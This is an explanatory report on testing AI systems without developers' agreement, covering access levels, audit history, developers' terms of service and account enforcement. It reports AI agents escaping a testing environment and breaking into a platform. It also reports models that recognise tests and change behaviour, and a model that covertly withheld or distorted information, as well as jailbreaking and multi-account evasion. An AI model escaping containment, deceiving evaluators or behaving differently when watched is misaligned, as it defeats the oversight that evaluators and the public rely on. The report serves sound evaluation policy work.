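# Evaluating AI systems without their developers' agreement

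## What testing without the developer's agreement means

An uninvited evaluation is a test of an AI system that its developer did not agree to. Government auditors, academics, journalists, campaign groups, security firms and rival companies all run such tests. Some open an ordinary customer account and type in questions. Others download a model and run it on their own computers, or work from leaked documents. In an invited evaluation, an outside party tests the system under an arrangement with the developer, often with access that the public lacks.

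The argument for testing AI systems without their developers' agreement starts from the developers' control over who tests them. In a 2024 post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, Shayne Longpre and coauthors pointed out that companies select the experts who test their models before release. Once millions of people were using the models, only a fairly small group, also chosen by the companies, had legal authorisation to probe them for risks. The argument against is that outsiders may test the wrong version with the wrong settings and publish misleading results.

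### What testers test

A model is a large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of numbers that the developer sets by training the model on data. Most people use models only through chatbot products such as ChatGPT or Claude, which combine a model with other software. The developer puts a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, ahead of whatever the user types. It may also add system-level safeguards, which are filters and monitors outside the model that can block a question or an answer. These are separate from any refusals that the developer trained into the model itself.

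Programmers usually reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which the Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, describes as a way for computer programs to send information to a platform and receive information back. An API lets a tester send thousands of questions overnight. But it may omit the chatbot's system prompt or use different filters, so the API and the chatbot can answer the same question differently even when they nominally use the same model. This is largely why attribution, or establishing which model, version and configuration produced a result, is hard.

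Many tests use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers can train on a benchmark once it is public, so some evaluators keep one private, known as a held-out benchmark. Scores also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, settings and effort the tester uses to bring out what a model can do. A low score may be due to a weak model or to too little effort by the tester.

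### Degrees of agreement

In a clear example of testing by invitation, OpenAI gave outside testers access to GPT-5 that no customer can buy. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), testers received early checkpoints (snapshots of the unfinished model) as well as the final candidates for launch. At least one had access with the safety filters switched off, and to a "helpful-only" version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The longest continuous access before release was between two and three weeks.

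An invitation can also come with tight conditions. In 2026 OpenAI agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the terms of the only outside investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. An invited tester therefore has the developer's permission but may still be unable to investigate deeply or freely.

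The developer at the other end only sells access to the public. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, used covert testing for *Artificial Intelligence*, its November 2026 report on four popular chatbots. It did not tell the developers that their user was an evaluator. A developer who sells an account agrees to ordinary use under its terms, and it seems a stretch to call that agreement to a test.

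Support from a developer can make it unclear whether an evaluation was done without its agreement. Masakhane, an African research community, built a benchmark called Uhura and ran it on OpenAI and Anthropic models through their commercial APIs. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, report that OpenAI supplied free credits and that several coauthors had ties to a model provider. By their account, OpenAI subsidised the evaluation but did not submit anything to it.

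A developer who releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, gives up most practical control over who tests it. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has evaluated Chinese models released this way. The developer has agreed to people running the model in general, but not to any particular test, so these evaluations still count as uninvited in this report.

Some developers have been asked to agree to testing but have not answered or not yet agreed. Longpre and coauthors complained of researcher access programmes that did not respond, which left people to choose between waiting and breaking company policy. A slow negotiation can look much the same from outside. In June 2026, The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to a voluntary federal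 security review. Yet the headline of Hale (2026), *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, suggests that Meta was still negotiating.

There is also a recent example of outright refusal. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model, Mythos 5.1, to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, noted that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release testing. About two weeks later, Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that the White House wanted American reviewers to see new OpenAI and Anthropic models first. By October, according to a Telegraph story carried in The Straits Times'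 *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the administration had dropped its request that developers not share unreleased models with the institute. This sequence makes it hard to tell how far the September refusal was Anthropic's own choice.

A developer's refusal matters most before release. Outsiders can't yet open an account or download the model, so the developer has something close to a veto over testing. Once the model is on sale, they can test it without the developer's invitation.

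### Routes to evidence

Uninvited testers have four main ways of getting evidence.

Public accounts and APIs give black-box access, which lets the tester send inputs and read outputs but not inspect the model or its surrounding software. This can show what a customer could get from the system on a given day, but it cannot show why the system produced it or rule out faults that did not appear. Similarly, CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, warns that a clean audit is not evidence that a program has no vulnerabilities. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that black-box tests for deception are losing value because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and adjust their behaviour. Apollo is an evaluation company with an obvious interest in deeper access, but the difficulty is real, and a tester who sees only outputs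 has few ways to check whether a model is doing this.

A tester who downloads a model's weights can repeat a test on an unchanging copy and examine the model's internals, which is called white-box access. Testing this copy does not show how the developer's own hosted product behaves with its filters and system prompt. The method also works only for models whose weights are available to download.

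Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much access to a model's internals helps an auditor. They trained small "probe" networks to carry out audits, varying the probes' access to the internals, number of queries, and size. For estimating how differently a model treats two groups, more queries and a larger probe helped more than deeper access did. For lie detection, which they tested on four open-weight language models, the only crucial increase in access was to the first internal layer, the one nearest the model's output. Access to the internals was decisive when they simulated a developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to some other input. The fairness and manipulation results come from small classifiers that the researchers trained themselves, so they may not carry over to frontier systems. Still, the manipulation result suggests one reason to test covertly,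 which is that a developer who does not know which user is the auditor cannot easily prepare special answers.

Leaked records, such as crime forecasts from the policing software company PredPol, can show what a system did in use, but not whether the records are complete or what the system would have done with other inputs.

Reconstructed predictions come from a surrogate, a model or formula that the evaluator builds to imitate a system outsiders cannot query. Researchers have tried this with COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. Evaluators can use a surrogate to estimate how the hidden system's output would change if its inputs changed, but they cannot show that the two match beyond the cases where someone has compared them.

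### Where the practice comes from

Testing people who have not agreed to it is much older than AI. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace it to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups worked with researchers to document racial discrimination. Civil rights statutes did not yet exist, so the groups had to rely on persuading people with evidence. By the 1960s fair housing groups were using paired testing, according to the US Department of Housing and Urban Development's *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014). In a paired test, two testers pose as home-seekers who match in income and circumstances and differ only in one trait, such as race.

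The method works because the tests are paired. If a letting agent tells a Black applicant about one flat, the unequal treatment becomes visible only when a white applicant with the same finances asks the same agent and hears about two. The department first used the method nationally in 1977, with 300 Black and 300 white testers in 40 metropolitan areas, according to HUD's *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (1979). Its 2012 study ran 8,047 paired tests. Agents rarely refused anyone an appointment, but in the rental tests white testers were 9 percentage points more likely than Black testers to hear about more available units. The study put most weight on a net measure, the share of tests that favoured the white tester minus the share that favoured the minority tester. Agents also treat people differently for random reasons, and the subtraction removes much of that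 noise. Chatbots pose the same problem because their answers vary from one attempt to the next.

Consumer groups contributed the practice of buying products anonymously to test them. Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit founded in 1936, has staff or "secret shoppers" buy products at full retail price and accepts no samples for testing, according to its *Research & Testing*. Manufacturers therefore cannot supply a specially prepared unit. The analogy with AI is imperfect because a hosted model, unlike a toaster, may change after purchase.

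The practice of publishing flaws that the vendor never asked anyone to find comes from computer security. In *Wearing Many Hats*, Goerzen and Coleman describe how hackers in the 1990s negotiated norms for openly disclosing vulnerabilities and became respectable professionals in the process.

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, brought the housing tradition to internet platforms. They set out five designs:

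- **Code audit:** researchers obtain the algorithm and examine it.
- **Noninvasive user audit:** ordinary users report or share what a platform showed them.
- **Scraping audit:** a program sends repeated queries and records the results.
- **Sock puppet audit:** programs pose as users whose characteristics the researchers vary.
- **Crowdsourced audit:** recruited people do the same job as the sock puppets.

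They doubted that reading code would reveal much, since an algorithm's behaviour depends on the data it processes. They thought the crowdsourced design was the most promising, partly because it carried less legal risk.

One ethical problem with audits bears directly on AI testing. An audit fails if its subjects know about it, so auditors don't get the informed consent that research normally requires. Sandvig and colleagues accept this only where the question is important enough. They contrast discrimination studies with the work of a Columbia business professor who studied customer service by sending New York restaurants letters that falsely claimed food poisoning. The owners of two dozen restaurants sued.

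Algorithm audits also differ from housing audits in their target. Housing audits estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, none of whom mattered individually. An algorithm audit usually examines one named company. Sandvig and colleagues wrote that this gives it an "inherently oppositional character", and they expected organised corporate resistance.

Amazon's dispute with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) fits that expectation. As Vecchione and colleagues recount, the ACLU tested Amazon's face recognition product, which falsely matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had ignored its recommended confidence threshold of 99% for public safety uses. The ACLU replied that it had used the default setting of 80%. The test is good evidence about the product at that default, but provides little evidence about the error rate at 99%.

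### Who tests now

State bodies seek access to AI models to learn about threats to security and the public, sometimes before anyone else. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes this access from that of third-party evaluators, who aim to provide assurance about a model, and of cybersecurity researchers and firms, who use models in defence. An organisation can work both with and without a developer's invitation. METR ran only some of its model evaluations in partnership with developers, according to the website that carries its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

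Academics mostly want publishable findings that generalise. Newsrooms look for harm to identifiable people. The Markup, an American news outlet, recruited a panel who installed a custom browser that recorded what Facebook and YouTube showed them. Campaign groups such as the ACLU want to change policy. Security vendors often sell protection against the flaws they report, so alarming results help their sales. Rivals have the most obvious motive, but their findings can still be right. In one of Sandvig and colleagues' examples, competitors were among those who noticed that American Airlines' booking system listed the airline's own flights first, and the airline's president later defended the practice before Congress. Developers have a particular reason to be wary of rivals, because a competitor can use ordinary API access to train a copy of a model as well as to test it.

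Nobody has a full count of these groups. Adan and colleagues partly map them, covering twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and the ten state institutes that took part in three international joint testing exercises. They call the African sample a mapping, not a census, and the study leaves out newsrooms, campaigners, vendors and rivals. The institutes that led each joint exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new test tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record of it or Canada's institute running a model in any of the exercises, so national wealth doesn't fully explain which institutes ran models.

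Adan and colleagues call an evaluation independent when the evaluators can use their own judgement, publish without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their resources, and run, repeat and continue their tests. By that standard, testing without an invitation does not by itself make evaluators independent, because those who rely on a company's API or free credits can lose both their freedom to publish and their ability to test. The researchers rated only two of the twelve projects high on independence: Sunbird AI in Uganda, which paid for computing with a foundation grant, and SAfriSenti, a South African university project that ran mostly on its own hardware. They acknowledge that the rating partly follows from their definition. The sums involved were small, though, and Sunbird's study needed about 20 hours of processor time. None of the twelve projects documented access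 to a proprietary model before its release, so their findings came too late to affect the decision to launch.

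## Deciding whether the developer's agreement is needed

An evaluator who wants to test an AI system already on sale can ask the developer first or start without asking. People disagree about which serves the public better, and much of the disagreement is about what a test should prove.

### The case for going ahead

When a developer sells a product to the public, critics can buy it too. Consumer Reports does not ask manufacturers before testing the products it buys, and there seems to be little reason to treat a chatbot subscription very differently.

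In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), experts whom the state's governor had asked for advice supported widespread testing by outsiders. They argued that thousands of people are willing to look for risks, far more than do this work inside the companies or under contract to them. These outsiders, they wrote, are also more varied than the developers' staff and have no commercial or contractual ties to the companies. But the experts also wrote that outside evaluators need developers' permission.

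A stronger argument is that developers can decide whether testing happens at all when it depends on their agreement. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Google DeepMind as promising to use outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI as promising to do so "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 25% for third-party replication. That developer had promised outside stress tests of its safeguards only where it judged that a release warranted them, and had not explicitly committed to having its evaluations replicated.

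Developers can also control publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. One excerpt requires assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before they publish, and treats the outputs of unreleased models, and anything assessors discover by using those models, as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several assessors have published after such a review. It does not say how often it has asked for changes or refused approval. Another excerpt lifts the duty of confidentiality from noncommercial research that uses a publicly available version, so even under these contracts OpenAI has less control over findings about public products.

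Adan and colleagues argue, following the researcher Meredith Whittaker, that people who depend on a company's infrastructure have a reason to avoid findings that might lead the company to refuse them access next time, even if nobody there threatens them.

### The developers' case

Developers reply that a useful test requires inside knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build the most advanced models, makes this case in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). A developer's own teams know their systems deeply. To replicate their results, an outsider may need a nearly identical version of the model, the original prompts and the scoring rules, because small changes in wording or settings can shift the answers. The Forum adds that outside methods vary in quality, and that few people have both skill at testing models and expertise in a field such as biology.

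Research from outside the industry supports the worry about misleading results. *P2NIA* (2025), a paper on auditing algorithms, shows with a proof and an example that an auditor who doesn't know what data a platform handles can get a biased estimate of how its model behaves. Suppose an auditor tests a lending model on invented applicants. The gap in approvals between men and women in the test may differ from the gap among the lender's real customers, however many applicants the auditor invents. To fix this, the paper proposes a scheme in which the platform and the auditor cooperate while keeping personal data private.

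Evaluation is also harder when a model recognises that it is being tested. In an experiment Apollo Research ran with OpenAI, the model o3 took covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information, 13.2% of the time. When the researchers removed the reasoning in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, the rate rose to 24.2%. An outsider with an ordinary account cannot edit a model's reasoning this way, and might well have reported the lower figure.

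Security is another concern. The Forum would give assessors only the minimum information they need, and only after they have shown that they can protect it. But the risk comes mostly from deep access. A tester with a customer account receives no trade secrets to leak, but could still publish a working method for getting past a safety filter. Not all security specialists think caution should take priority. The first recommendation in RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* is not to let security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation.

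These are good reasons to distrust a careless test, but much weaker reasons to let developers decide whether a test takes place. According to the Forum, developers engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", but the developers themselves judge what is meaningful. The Forum also concedes that the most dangerous attacks may come to light only after release, when many different people probe the system, which is a good reason to have honest testers among them.

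### The case for going inside

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) share the developers' doubts about what outsiders can learn, but conclude that auditors should have much more access. They argue that only non-public information can support strong assurance about a company. A developer runs many models at once, including some used only internally, and the one on sale may be the best behaved. The developer can also change a filter or connect a new tool after the test, so the result may no longer describe the product.

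They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one system and largely take the company's word for the rest. A typical conclusion would be that, in three weeks, they found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At the second level, auditors work for months, reproduce some of the company's own tests and check that it followed its release rules. At the third, they monitor the company continuously and can examine any part of it. The fourth is meant to detect determined cheating, to the standard of an arms control treaty.

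Brundage and colleagues thought that audits in January 2026 reached the lowest level at best, and very roughly estimated that an audit at that level cost $300,000 to $600,000. They did not think the top two levels were feasible yet. Many of them work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have an interest in more auditing, but they acknowledge that an invited audit at the lower levels would probably miss deliberate deception.

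They also call evaluations without non-public information important and easier to scale up, and they want a safe harbour for people who test in good faith. They point out that an invitation can spoil some tests. For example, an evaluator may want to know whether a developer would notice someone splitting a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts. If the developer has given those accounts special treatment, the evaluator learns little about what would happen to a criminal.

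### What each level of access can support

Brundage and colleagues' levels describe confidence in a whole company. For tests of a single model, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) has the more useful scale. Its taxonomy separates access to the model, information about it, and time to test it, then combines them into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. The first row of the table, an ordinary customer's access, falls below the lowest level. Two other entries in the table are technical terms. Fine-tuning means training a model further, here on the evaluator's own data, and log-probabilities show the likelihood the model assigned to each possible next piece of text.

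| Access | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Public product only | An ordinary account or commercial API, after release | A customer could get this behaviour on this date |
| AL1 | Queries before release, versions without safety training, the model's written reasoning, a switch for the filters, basic information, at least 20 working days | The model has these obvious weaknesses or dangerous abilities; basic assurance at most |
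| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, log-probabilities, the filters' responses and details of the developer's test methods | A more reliable estimate of the most the model can do and how well its safeguards hold |
| AL3 | AL2 plus the model's full internal workings, a breakdown of its training data, complete internal test reports and more than 20 working days | The most accurate estimate available, including checks for deliberate underperformance and on the developer's own results |

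Charnock and colleagues think these levels match three standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, though the code is ambiguous and asks for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. They take AL1 to be best practice, AL2 the state of the art and AL3 something more innovative. When they wrote, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

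They say that a tester in the first row, who has only the commercial product, cannot reliably measure dangerous capabilities, because safeguards may hide what the model can do and usage limits may leave too few answers for reliable statistics. Yet that tester may have more time. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week before release, whereas a customer can keep testing for as long as the product is on sale. Someone who downloads an open-weight model fits the scale even less well, because they can examine the model's internals as an AL3 tester can, but may have almost none of the information that AL3 includes.

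Extra access also helps less than one might expect for some questions. Goyal and colleagues scored lie detectors on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors without access to the model's internals averaged 0.90 after learning from 3,000 examples. Those with access to one internal layer scored 0.92 with only 100, so thirty times as much data nearly made up for the missing access. But when the researchers tested detectors with full access on kinds of lies they had not trained on, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67, so an evaluator with full access could still be badly wrong about a new kind of deception.

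Evaluators can show that a public product has a particular fault without the developer's cooperation. A tester who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot through an ordinary account has shown that this can happen. AL3 access would help explain the cause, but it isn't needed to show that the fault exists. A tester who tries and fails to get such advice has shown very little, so evaluators need cooperation mainly for claims that a system lacks a fault, and for claims about causes or about how often something happens among real users.

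### What the evaluator gives up

In March 2026 the evaluation organisation METR sent one staff member to Anthropic for three weeks to attack some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments, METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Customers cannot reach those systems, so they could not have found the vulnerabilities themselves.

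Getting such depth may reduce an evaluator's independence. Adan and colleagues' standard of independence also covers whether evaluators can choose their targets without approval and run hostile tests without risking their access. OpenAI could redact the report of the team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, so the team fell short of that standard at least on publishing. Payment can also weaken independence. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, some of whom decline, and never makes payment depend on the results. But an assessor who hopes for another contract, or early access to the next model, still has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues point to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from consulting for it before Enron collapsed in scandal.

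Better terms could reduce this drawback. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) distinguishes "collaborative" audits, which lack safeguards against conflicts of interest, from audits that combine access with such safeguards. In their work on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues propose letting developers redact sensitive details while the evaluator keeps editorial control and states whether any redaction mattered to the conclusions. This would give developers much less control than a right to approve publication. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting evaluators with access similar to an employee's. In Illinois, SB 315 requires large developers to retain an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law. This makes it harder for developers to refuse examination altogether, though they still hire the auditor.

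An evaluator who works without the developer's agreement remains free to choose what to investigate and to publish the findings, but can't test the system before release and usually can't confirm which settings produced a result. The evaluator also isn't fully independent, because the developer can still close their account.

### Questions to settle before starting

An evaluator can turn these arguments into a few questions about whether a test is justified. Whether the test is lawful or breaks the terms of service is a separate matter.

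The result of an evaluation should matter to people other than the tester. One way to check is to name someone, such as a patient or a regulator, who would act differently on learning it. The false food-poisoning letters sent to New York restaurants would fail this test. An evaluation by a rival or a security vendor can pass it even if the motive is selfish.

The evaluator should also consider how bad the harm would be if the suspected fault is real and nobody reports it. Grave harm justifies more secrecy and more inconvenience to the developer, but it can also make the test more hazardous. In biosecurity, as Brundage and colleagues note, even the questions and answer keys may be too sensitive to publish widely. For the most dangerous subjects, an invited evaluation, or one by a government body with secure facilities, is usually better.

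Normally the evaluator should ask for access, set a deadline and keep a record of the reply, unless a warning would spoil the test. Asking takes little effort and may bring information, such as the confidence threshold that Amazon and the ACLU disputed, that prevents a mistake. Silence or refusal does not make it wrong to test a public product, but it does limit the conclusions. If a developer refuses AL2 access, more testing through a customer account cannot support an AL2 claim.

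Danger to third parties deserves the most weight, and a serious risk to them should stop a test even if everything else favours it. Third parties include other customers, people whose personal data the system holds, and the owners of any website or computer that an AI agent might reach. OpenAI's own agents escaped from its testing environment, so an outsider with a smaller budget should not readily assume that a home-made environment will contain an agent.

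Finally, the evaluator should check whether a less intrusive method would give the same answer. Invented records can often replace real ones, and a mock website can replace a live one. If the question is about an open-weight model itself, the evaluator can download a copy and test that instead of using the developer's service.

### Two hypothetical cases

Suppose a pharmacists' association suspects that a popular chatbot overlooks dangerous combinations of medicines. It asks the developer for access, without revealing its test questions, and hears nothing. Two months later, its staff open ordinary accounts, invent patients and ask about each of 200 combinations that standard references list as dangerous. They ask each question ten times because the answers vary.

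This test should go ahead. Patients may act on what the chatbot tells them, and a missed combination could kill someone. The association has asked for the test. Nobody will take the advice it produces, and any pharmacist can already look up the information. Testing through the API would be less intrusive but wouldn't be enough, because the API might carry different instructions from the chatbot that patients use.

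The association still has to be careful about what it publishes. It can report how often the chatbot missed a danger in its own 200 questions, but it can't turn this into a failure rate for real patients because it doesn't know what they ask, a problem that *P2NIA* identifies. It also can't say that the underlying model lacks the knowledge, since a filter or the developer's instructions might have caused the misses. If the chatbot gets every question right, the association has learned that it handles those questions well, which falls far short of showing that it is safe for patients.

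Suppose a security firm wants to know whether an AI agent that anyone can rent would break into a hospital's computers. The firm plans to test the agent on a real hospital's booking system and publish the result the same week it launches a product that blocks such attacks. It tells neither the hospital nor the developer.

The firm is asking a good question about a grave harm. Its commercial motive is a reason to check its figures carefully, but not enough to rule out the test. The plan is unacceptable because the agent might disable a system that patients depend on, and because the firm could learn much the same from a replica with invented records, run on its own isolated machines. The developer's agreement would not make the plan acceptable, because the hospital and its patients would bear the risk and the developer has no right to accept it for them.

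## What terms of service forbid and what developers permit

Anyone who opens an account with an AI developer accepts a contract that usually forbids some of what safety testers do. The developer can enforce it by closing the account, without going to court. For most testers, losing the account is probably a more pressing concern than whether a court would enforce the contract.

### The current rules

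A developer's terms of service are its contract with customers, and its usage policy, which is part of that contract, lists what customers may not do with the product. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026, and ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, dates the current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* to 12 November. Both companies' terms of service are older. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect on 1 January 2026, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) on 8 October 2025.

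The table compares these four documents on the points that matter to someone testing through an individual account. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model answers it when it should refuse. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text the model will read, such as a web page.

| Activity | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past safeguards | Forbidden, as is "unsolicited safety testing" | Forbidden "without prior authorization", including jailbreaking and prompt injection |
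| Reverse engineering | Forbidden, unless the law overrides the ban | Forbidden, unless the law overrides the ban |
| Automated collection | Forbidden | Forbidden, except through the API or with explicit permission |
| Training models on outputs | Forbidden for models meant as substitutes for OpenAI's | Forbidden for any AI model without prior authorization |
| Publishing benchmarks | "Model evaluation and benchmarking" allowed, if nobody uses the outputs to train substitutes | Absent from the consumer terms' list of forbidden uses, but the list includes conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to "reputational harms" |
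| False identity | Registration details must be accurate and complete | Account details must be accurate and complete; no using several accounts to avoid detection, and no new account after a ban |
| Regional limits | No use in countries under US embargo | No use outside the regions Anthropic supports |

Businesses and programmers who use the APIs sign separate agreements, but the usage policies apply to them too. OpenAI bars API customers from reverse engineering and from using outputs to develop competing models. Anthropic's commercial terms, which ConductAtlas dates to 17 June 2025, contain similar bans.

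How testers collect answers often causes more trouble under the terms of service than what they ask. Suppose the pharmacists' association from the earlier example wants to put its 200 questions to ChatGPT ten times each. Using a script would break OpenAI's ban on automated collection, which typing all 2,000 by hand would avoid. Anthropic has a similar ban for its chatbot. Both companies sell an API for automated use, but its answers may differ from the chatbot's. The bans therefore discourage the most careful testers, who need many repetitions, from testing the chatbot itself.

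OpenAI's ban on "unsolicited safety testing" is harder to interpret, because OpenAI does not define the phrase. It may apply only to people who use OpenAI's models to probe somebody else's systems. The more natural reading is that nobody may test OpenAI's own models for safety without being asked, which would rule out the pharmacists' project however they typed the questions. But OpenAI permits evaluation and benchmarking in the same document. A benchmark of arithmetic is clearly allowed, but a benchmark of how often a model gives dangerous advice could fall under either rule. The ban is at least a year old, since it was already in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect on 29 October of that year.

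*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek as of November 2025. All five banned platform abuse, which often included breaching guardrails and evading bans. Anthropic had the most detailed rules, followed by OpenAI. The researchers used Anthropic's terms as their starting template, which may slightly exaggerate how much more detailed they appear.

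Testers have to guess what the vaguer rules at Google, xAI and DeepSeek mean, so those rules don't necessarily give them more freedom. Google had also spread its rules across its generative AI policy, Gemini API terms and general API terms, and Davidson and colleagues found it difficult to know which applied. xAI sends disputes to Texas and DeepSeek sends them to Hangzhou, so a tester elsewhere would find it hard to contest either company's interpretation.

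The evidence on Meta is older. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that Meta was among the companies whose terms prohibited jailbreaking and similar research. Meta also reserved the right to withdraw a researcher's permission to use Llama 2, even though it was an open-weight model.

### Why developers want these rules

The most obvious reason for these rules is misuse. A developer can't tell from a single message whether someone asking for a nerve agent recipe is a researcher or a poisoner, and a working jailbreak is equally useful to both. The harm from failed safeguards can be large. Davidson and colleagues cite a count of at least 20,000 images that users of xAI's chatbot Grok generated in about two weeks from 25 December 2025, in a wave of sexualised pictures of women and children made without consent. xAI's terms already banned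 the images of children, and the company had said it would suspend offenders, but the images continued to appear. The episode supports enforcing rules against misuse, but not relying on them alone. Davidson and colleagues think users, rather than xAI's own checks, brought the problem to light.

Developers also want to stop rivals from copying their models through distillation, in which a company sends a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. OpenAI argues that this can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. In a November 2026 report, the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and a second House committee wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. Such harvesting helps explain the rules on accurate registration, multiple accounts and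 regions. OpenAI and Anthropic also have a commercial reason to stop customers from building cheaper substitutes, and the rules serve that purpose equally well.

Developers also restrict use to protect their reputations, and Anthropic is unusually open about this. Its terms forbid customers from conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". Read literally, this could cover an accurate report of a serious fault, since such a report should hurt the company's reputation.

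### How the rules affect honest testers

Honest testers often have to do the same things as the people these rules target. They have to try to get past a safeguard to learn whether it works. Testing whether a developer notices misuse spread across several accounts means opening several accounts and trying to avoid detection, which Anthropic specifically forbids.

The bans on training can affect evaluators who have no wish to compete. Some lie detectors and surrogates are small models that researchers train on a larger model's answers. OpenAI's ban covers only models meant as alternatives to its own, so a lie detector would probably be allowed. Anthropic's covers the use of outputs to train any AI model, so a researcher would need permission first. OpenAI's ban also applies when outputs from an evaluation are "later used or supplied" for training substitutes. An evaluator who publishes thousands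 of transcripts so that others can check the work may be supplying training data to a rival. OpenAI probably did not intend to cover that evaluator, but the wording leaves this unclear. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the revised training rules as a clarification of existing restrictions.

Some bans concern the subject of the conversation. OpenAI forbids using its services to predict whether someone will commit a crime from personal traits alone, and Anthropic forbids using Claude to suggest decisions about arrest or sentencing. These rules are sensible for police forces, but an auditor who suspects that a model gives harsher predictions for Black defendants has to ask it for predictions, even if every defendant is invented. Davidson and colleagues found similar problems in psychology, where experiments often involve deception or invented personas. They also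 noted that OpenAI required its own review and approval for security and intelligence work but provided no direct link for requesting it.

### Enforcement

Anthropic says that if it suspects a violation, it may warn a user, slow down or limit the account, suspend it, or close it. It added warnings in November 2026, according to ConductAtlas. Anthropic also tells users that a blocked request does not by itself mean they have broken the rules, which should reassure a tester who sets off a filter. If Anthropic limits a tester's account, the tester's later results may no longer reflect what other customers get.

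OpenAI can suspend or close an account if it determines that the user broke its rules or could cause harm, and users can appeal to its support team. Users in Europe have somewhat more protection. Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain, the company must act "reasonably and objectively" when it decides to suspend someone, and must normally make reasonable efforts to give notice before closing an account. Individual users there can also go to a local court, whereas under the American terms most disputes go to private arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening the account. The advantage is smaller for users in Europe who use an account for business, because California law and courts then apply.

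Midjourney, which makes an image generator, issued the best-documented bans. The artist Reid Southen tested the generator and reported that it had a "visual plagiarism problem". According to Longpre and colleagues, Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning, explanation or refund, and his losses quickly reached hundreds of dollars. The company also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open a new account. It added a threat to its terms for users who knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You." Southen coauthored the paper, so this account is first-hand but gives only his side.

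Longpre and colleagues also knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection during public interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. They thought Midjourney suspended researchers most often and that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. Without counts of tests or bans, nobody can estimate how likely a given tester is to lose an account.

Even an unlikely ban can deter researchers if it would disrupt enough of their work. A university lab may use the same account for several projects, so a ban over one jailbreaking study could stop all of them. Longpre and colleagues reported that researchers had an incentive to choose safer subjects, such as text prompts instead of more provocative images, and to share sensitive findings only with close contacts. Many preferred to study Llama models, which they could run on their own machines without an account.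 These observations come from informal conversations among the coauthors and their colleagues. As the coauthors acknowledge, this sample leaves out people whom the rules deterred completely, so it may understate the problem.

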